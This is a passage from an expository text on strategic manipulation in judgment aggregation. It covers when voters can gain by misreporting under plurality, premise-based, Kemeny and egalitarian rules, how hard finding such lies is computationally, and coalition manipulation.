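Under plurality, a false ballot can help only by making the false judgment win. The voter in the earlier example believes $bca$ and reports $cba$ to prevent $cab$. If she knows nothing about the other ballots, she can't rule out that four of seven voters, including her, believe $bca$ and the other three believe $cab$. In that case, $bca$ wins if she votes honestly. If she reports $cba$, $bca$ and $cab$ tie at three votes each, and the example's tie-breaking order makes $cab$ win.

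The protection disappears if voters learn from a poll which judgment is ahead. A voter who knows that $cab$ will win if she is honest can't make things worse by voting for $cba$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover plurality elections with published polls.

Some rules can be manipulated even by a voter who doesn't know the other ballots. The *average-voter rule* picks the submitted ballot with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. Suppose the feasible judgments are 110, 100, 101 and 011, and ties go to 011, then 110, then 101. A voter who holds 110 and cares only about the first issue wants to avoid 011. Reporting 100, the exact opposite of 011, never makes 011 win when it would otherwise lose, and sometimes stops it from winning. For example, if the other two ballots are 011 and 101, an honest vote produces a three-way tie that 011 wins, but reporting 100 makes 101 win. The Kemeny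 rule with the same tie-breaking order has the same weakness.

### How much to hide under premise-based voting

For premise-based voting, the result depends on what voters want. The table covers agendas with a single conclusion that holds exactly when every premise does.

| What voters care about | Is premise-based voting safe? |
|---|---|
| Only the conclusion | No, even if they know nothing |
| The conclusion first, then the number of premises | Yes, if the votes on two premises are secret |
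| All issues equally | Yes, even with full information |
| Only the premises | Yes, even with full information |

For an opponent of tenure who cares only about the conclusion, voting no on every premise is weakly dominant, so she can lie without knowing how others will vote. A voter who counts all issues equally can't benefit from lying, because she gains at most the conclusion and must lose at least one premise to gain it. That argument requires a single conclusion, so it fails when the committee also votes on the office that comes with tenure.

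The tenure committee members who faced the game of chicken put the conclusion first but also cared about the premises. Hiding the votes on one premise doesn't deter such voters from lying. A voter who knows that all the other premises will pass can safely deny the hidden one, because the lie either blocks the conclusion or changes nothing. If the votes on two premises are secret, then for all she knows, everyone else might reject one of them. The conclusion would then fail without her help, and denying another premise could only overturn a finding she agrees with.

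The votes on the conclusion must also be secret, although the formal statement of the theorem leaves them visible. Suppose three members judge research, teaching and service. Member 1 thinks only the service is poor, member 2 favours tenure, and member 3 opposes tenure but approves of the service. If member 1 knows this about the others, she can infer that member 2 accepts every premise and that member 3 rejects research or teaching. She is then certain to block tenure if she votes no on both research and teaching.

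Terzopoulou and Endriss call the withheld information negligible because it shrinks as a share of all possible profiles. With three voters and ten premises, the other two can vote in 1,048,576 ways, and hiding their votes on two premises leaves a voter unsure among only 16 of them. The original tenure agenda has only two premises, so hiding both hides all of the others' votes.

The larger weakness is the assumption that voters never take risks. Suppose member 3 of the original committee, who holds 010, considers reporting 000 without knowing anything about the other two ballots. Of the 16 possible combinations, the lie costs her the finding on research in eight, blocks tenure in two of those eight, and makes no difference in the rest. Under the model, she will be honest. But if she thinks all 16 are equally likely, she gains on average by lying whenever she cares more than four times as much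 about tenure as about research, as someone who truly puts the conclusion first does.

### Expecting other voters to lie

A voter may also suspect that the others are lying. In *Strategic manipulation in judgment aggregation under higher-level reasoning*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) assign voters levels of reasoning. A level-one voter expects everyone else to be honest, a level-two voter expects everyone else to reason at level one, and so on. Voters know what kind of information the others have, though not necessarily its content.

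If a rule is safe at level one, it is safe at every level. Nobody at level one has a reason to lie, so a level-two voter also expects honest ballots. She faces the same choice as a level-one voter and votes honestly, and the argument repeats at each higher level. Plurality with at least seven voters who know nothing about one another is therefore safe however deeply they reason.

Deeper reasoning by voters doesn't reliably make a manipulable rule safe. In one example, a party opens a new post if exactly one of its leader and deputy asks for it. The leader wants the post, the deputy doesn't, and each knows what the other wants.

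| Level of both | Leader's vote | Deputy's vote | Does the post open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |

At level one the deputy lies to block the post. At level two the leader anticipates this and votes no, so that the deputy's lie opens the post. At level four both are honest, but a level-five voter who expects honest votes is in the same position as a level-one voter, so the cycle starts again. For the same reason, no rule that is unsafe at level one can be safe at two consecutive levels. Terzopoulou and Endriss cite experiments suggesting that people usually reason at most three levels deep, so a rule that is safe only at every fourth level offers little protection.

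### Lies that are hard to find

A voter who knows every ballot may still be unable to work out which lie would help her. The *manipulation problem* for a rule is to decide, given an agenda, a profile and a voter, whether some false ballot would bring the outcome nearer to her true judgment in Hamming distance. Endriss, Grandi and Porello proved in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that this problem is NP-complete for premise-based voting. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly.

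The proof encodes a logic problem as a vote. For any formula $\varphi$ with variables $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the premises are these variables and two more, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The conclusion is "$q_1$, or both $\varphi$ and $q_2$", and the agenda contains $m+2$ equivalent versions of it.

| | $p_1, \dots, p_m$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | all 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | all 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
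| Voter 3 | all 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest outcome | all 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voter 3 disagrees with the outcome on $m+3$ issues, namely $q_1$ and every version of the conclusion. She can't get $q_1$ accepted, but she has the deciding vote on every other premise. If some values of $p_1, \dots, p_m$ make $\varphi$ true, she can report them, accept $q_2$, and win every version of the conclusion. She then disagrees with the outcome on at most $m+2$ issues, namely $q_1$, $q_2$ and the $p$'s. If no such values exist, she can't gain. Deciding whether she can manipulate is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula can be true.

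*Complexity of manipulation and bribery in judgment aggregation* (Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to premise-based rules with any uniform quota, and to top-respecting and closeness-respecting preferences. *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, also by Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, shows that manipulation is NP-hard for this class of rules. It also proves W[2]-hardness for natural parameters of the problem, which is evidence that manipulation can stay hard even when those parameters are small.

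De Haan showed that manipulating the Kemeny rule is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class believed to be harder than NP. His version of the problem asks whether a voter can secure a given set of answers in every outcome that ties for best. Even to check whether a particular lie works, she has to compute the Kemeny outcome, which is already hard.

These results describe the worst case as agendas grow, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* warns against treating them as protection in practice. Most committees have small agendas. On the tenure agenda a voter has three false ballots to try, and a judge ranking four alternatives has 23. With 20 unconnected premises a voter has about a million false ballots, which a computer can check quickly under premise-based voting.

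Larger agendas don't guarantee protection either. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* (2024) proves that manipulation is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy under various rules, but it gives algorithms that search for successful lies by repeatedly calling a solver for logical constraints. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo use similar solvers to compute the outcomes of judgment aggregation rules. Any group that uses the Kemeny rule has to compute its outcome, and the software that makes this practical also helps a manipulator.

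### Voters who lie together

The tenure committee shows how a rule can resist manipulation by individuals but not by pairs. Suppose each member wants the outcome to differ from their own judgments on as few issues as possible, and the ballots are 111, 100 and 010. Premise-based voting returns 111, which differs from the judgments of members 2 and 3 on two issues each. Neither can get a closer outcome by misreporting alone. If both report 000, the outcome is 000, which differs from each of their judgments on only one issue.

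In *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016) count a group manipulation as successful if every member ends up strictly nearer to her own judgment. They show that independent and monotone rules, such as issue-wise majority, are safe against pairs of voters who measure nearness by the number of issues on which the outcome matches their judgment. Under such a rule, a voter who lies about an issue can only move its outcome away from her own view. Any issue that one partner gains must therefore change because of the other's lie, and the other loses it, so they can't both gain more issues than they lose.

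The result depends on weighting issues equally. Suppose three voters decide two unconnected issues by majority and hold the views 10, 01 and 00, so the outcome is 00. If voters 1 and 2 both report 11, both issues pass. Each of them wins the issue she supports and loses the one she opposes, as when legislators trade votes. Both benefit if each cares more about the issue she supports.

Equal weights no longer prevent manipulation when three voters coordinate. Suppose five voters decide three unconnected issues by majority, with ballots 011, 101, 110, 000 and 000. Every issue gets two yes votes, so the outcome is 000, at distance two from each of the first three voters. If those three all report 111, every issue passes and the distance falls to one, because each of them loses on the issue she opposes but wins on the two she supports.

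Botan and colleagues prove that with more than three voters and at least three unconnected issues, three partners acting together can manipulate any quota rule that treats all issues alike, unless its quota makes the votes irrelevant. The other voters' ballots can always be such that an issue passes only if all three partners support it, or passes if any of them does. In the example, the other two voters vote no on each issue, so a majority of the five requires all three partners' support. With exactly three voters, majority voting is safe from this manipulation but the unanimity rule isn't.

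Connections between the issues can restore protection against manipulation by groups. On the tax agenda, majority voting picks the median rate, and no coalition can gain by misreporting. To raise the rate, at least one member who wanted the old rate or a lower one must report a higher rate, and she likes the new result less. The same argument applies to lowering it.

| Voters who lie together | Issue-wise majority, unconnected issues, voters who count issues |
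|---|---|
| One | safe |
| Two | safe |
| Three, in a group of three | safe |
| Three or more, in a larger group | not safe with three or more issues |
| Any number, if members can back out | safe |

The last row covers coalitions whose members can't make one another follow the plan. Botan and colleagues call a coalition *fragile* if each member may return to her honest ballot. In the five-voter example, if only voter 1 returns to hers while her partners still report 111, the outcome is 011, which is exactly her judgment. If voters 1 and 2 both return to their honest ballots, the outcome is 001, which differs from voter 3's judgment on every issue.

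Under every independent and monotone rule, any coalition member whose lie affects the outcome would rather withdraw it, because returning to an honest ballot can only move the outcome on each issue towards that member's own view. A secret ballot makes this safeguard against collusion more credible, since partners can't see who broke the agreement. Under a show of hands, or among colleagues who will vote together again, a coalition can punish defectors.

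### Protecting the worst-off voter

A group that wants to avoid leaving anyone very dissatisfied may accept weaker protection against lying. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study two rules for such groups. *MaxHam* picks the feasible judgment that minimizes the distance to the farthest voter. *MaxEq* picks the one that minimizes the difference between the farthest and nearest voters' distances from it.

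Suppose the feasible judgments are 110000, 001100, 010000 and 111111, and two voters hold the first two. MaxHam returns 010000, which is at distance one from the first voter and three from the second. MaxEq returns 111111, which is at distance four from both, so it treats the voters equally but leaves both worse off than MaxHam does.

Neither rule always follows a consistent majority, and neither is immune to full manipulation. For example, if the feasible judgments are 000000, 110000, 111000 and 111111, and two voters hold 000000 and 111000, both rules return 110000. If the second voter instead reports 111111, both return 111000, her true judgment.

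With a fixed tie-breaking order, MaxHam does prevent two cruder kinds of manipulation. It satisfies *participation*, meaning that no voter gets a better outcome by staying away than by voting honestly. It is also *antipodally strategy-proof*, meaning that no voter gains by reporting the exact opposite of her judgment on every issue.

To see why abstaining can't help, let voter $i$ hold $x$, and let $M(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to the most distant of the other voters. Suppose the outcome is $z$ if she votes and $w$ if she stays away, and that $w$ is nearer to $x$. The rule chose $w$ without her, so $M(w) \le M(z)$. It chose $z$ when she voted, so

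$$\max\{M(z),\, d(x,z)\} \;\le\; \max\{M(w),\, d(x,w)\}.$$

The left side is at least $d(x,z)$, which is larger than $d(x,w)$, so the maximum on the right must be $M(w)$. Hence $M(w) \ge M(z)$, and the two are equal. So $z$ and $w$ are tied whether or not she votes, and the fixed order must choose the same one both times, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning rules out the opposite ballot, which is farthest from the outcomes she likes best and so can only count against them.

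MaxEq has neither guarantee. Suppose the feasible judgments are 00110, 00000, 01110, 10000 and 11111, and two voters hold 00000 and 01110. MaxEq returns 00110, at distance two from the first voter's judgment. If she reports 11111, the opposite of what she believes, MaxEq returns 10000, which is at distance four from both ballots but only one from her true judgment.

Participation matters in practice, because a rule without it can make a member regret attending the meeting. Protection against opposite ballots matters less. Voters often can't submit the opposite ballot. For example, a committee member who holds 100 can't submit 011, because it violates the university's rule. Even when they can, they are more likely to exaggerate than to reverse every answer, and MaxHam rewards exaggeration. The Kemeny rule satisfies participation, protects against opposite ballots and also prevents full manipulation,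 so a group that adopts MaxHam to protect its least satisfied member gives up some protection against lying.
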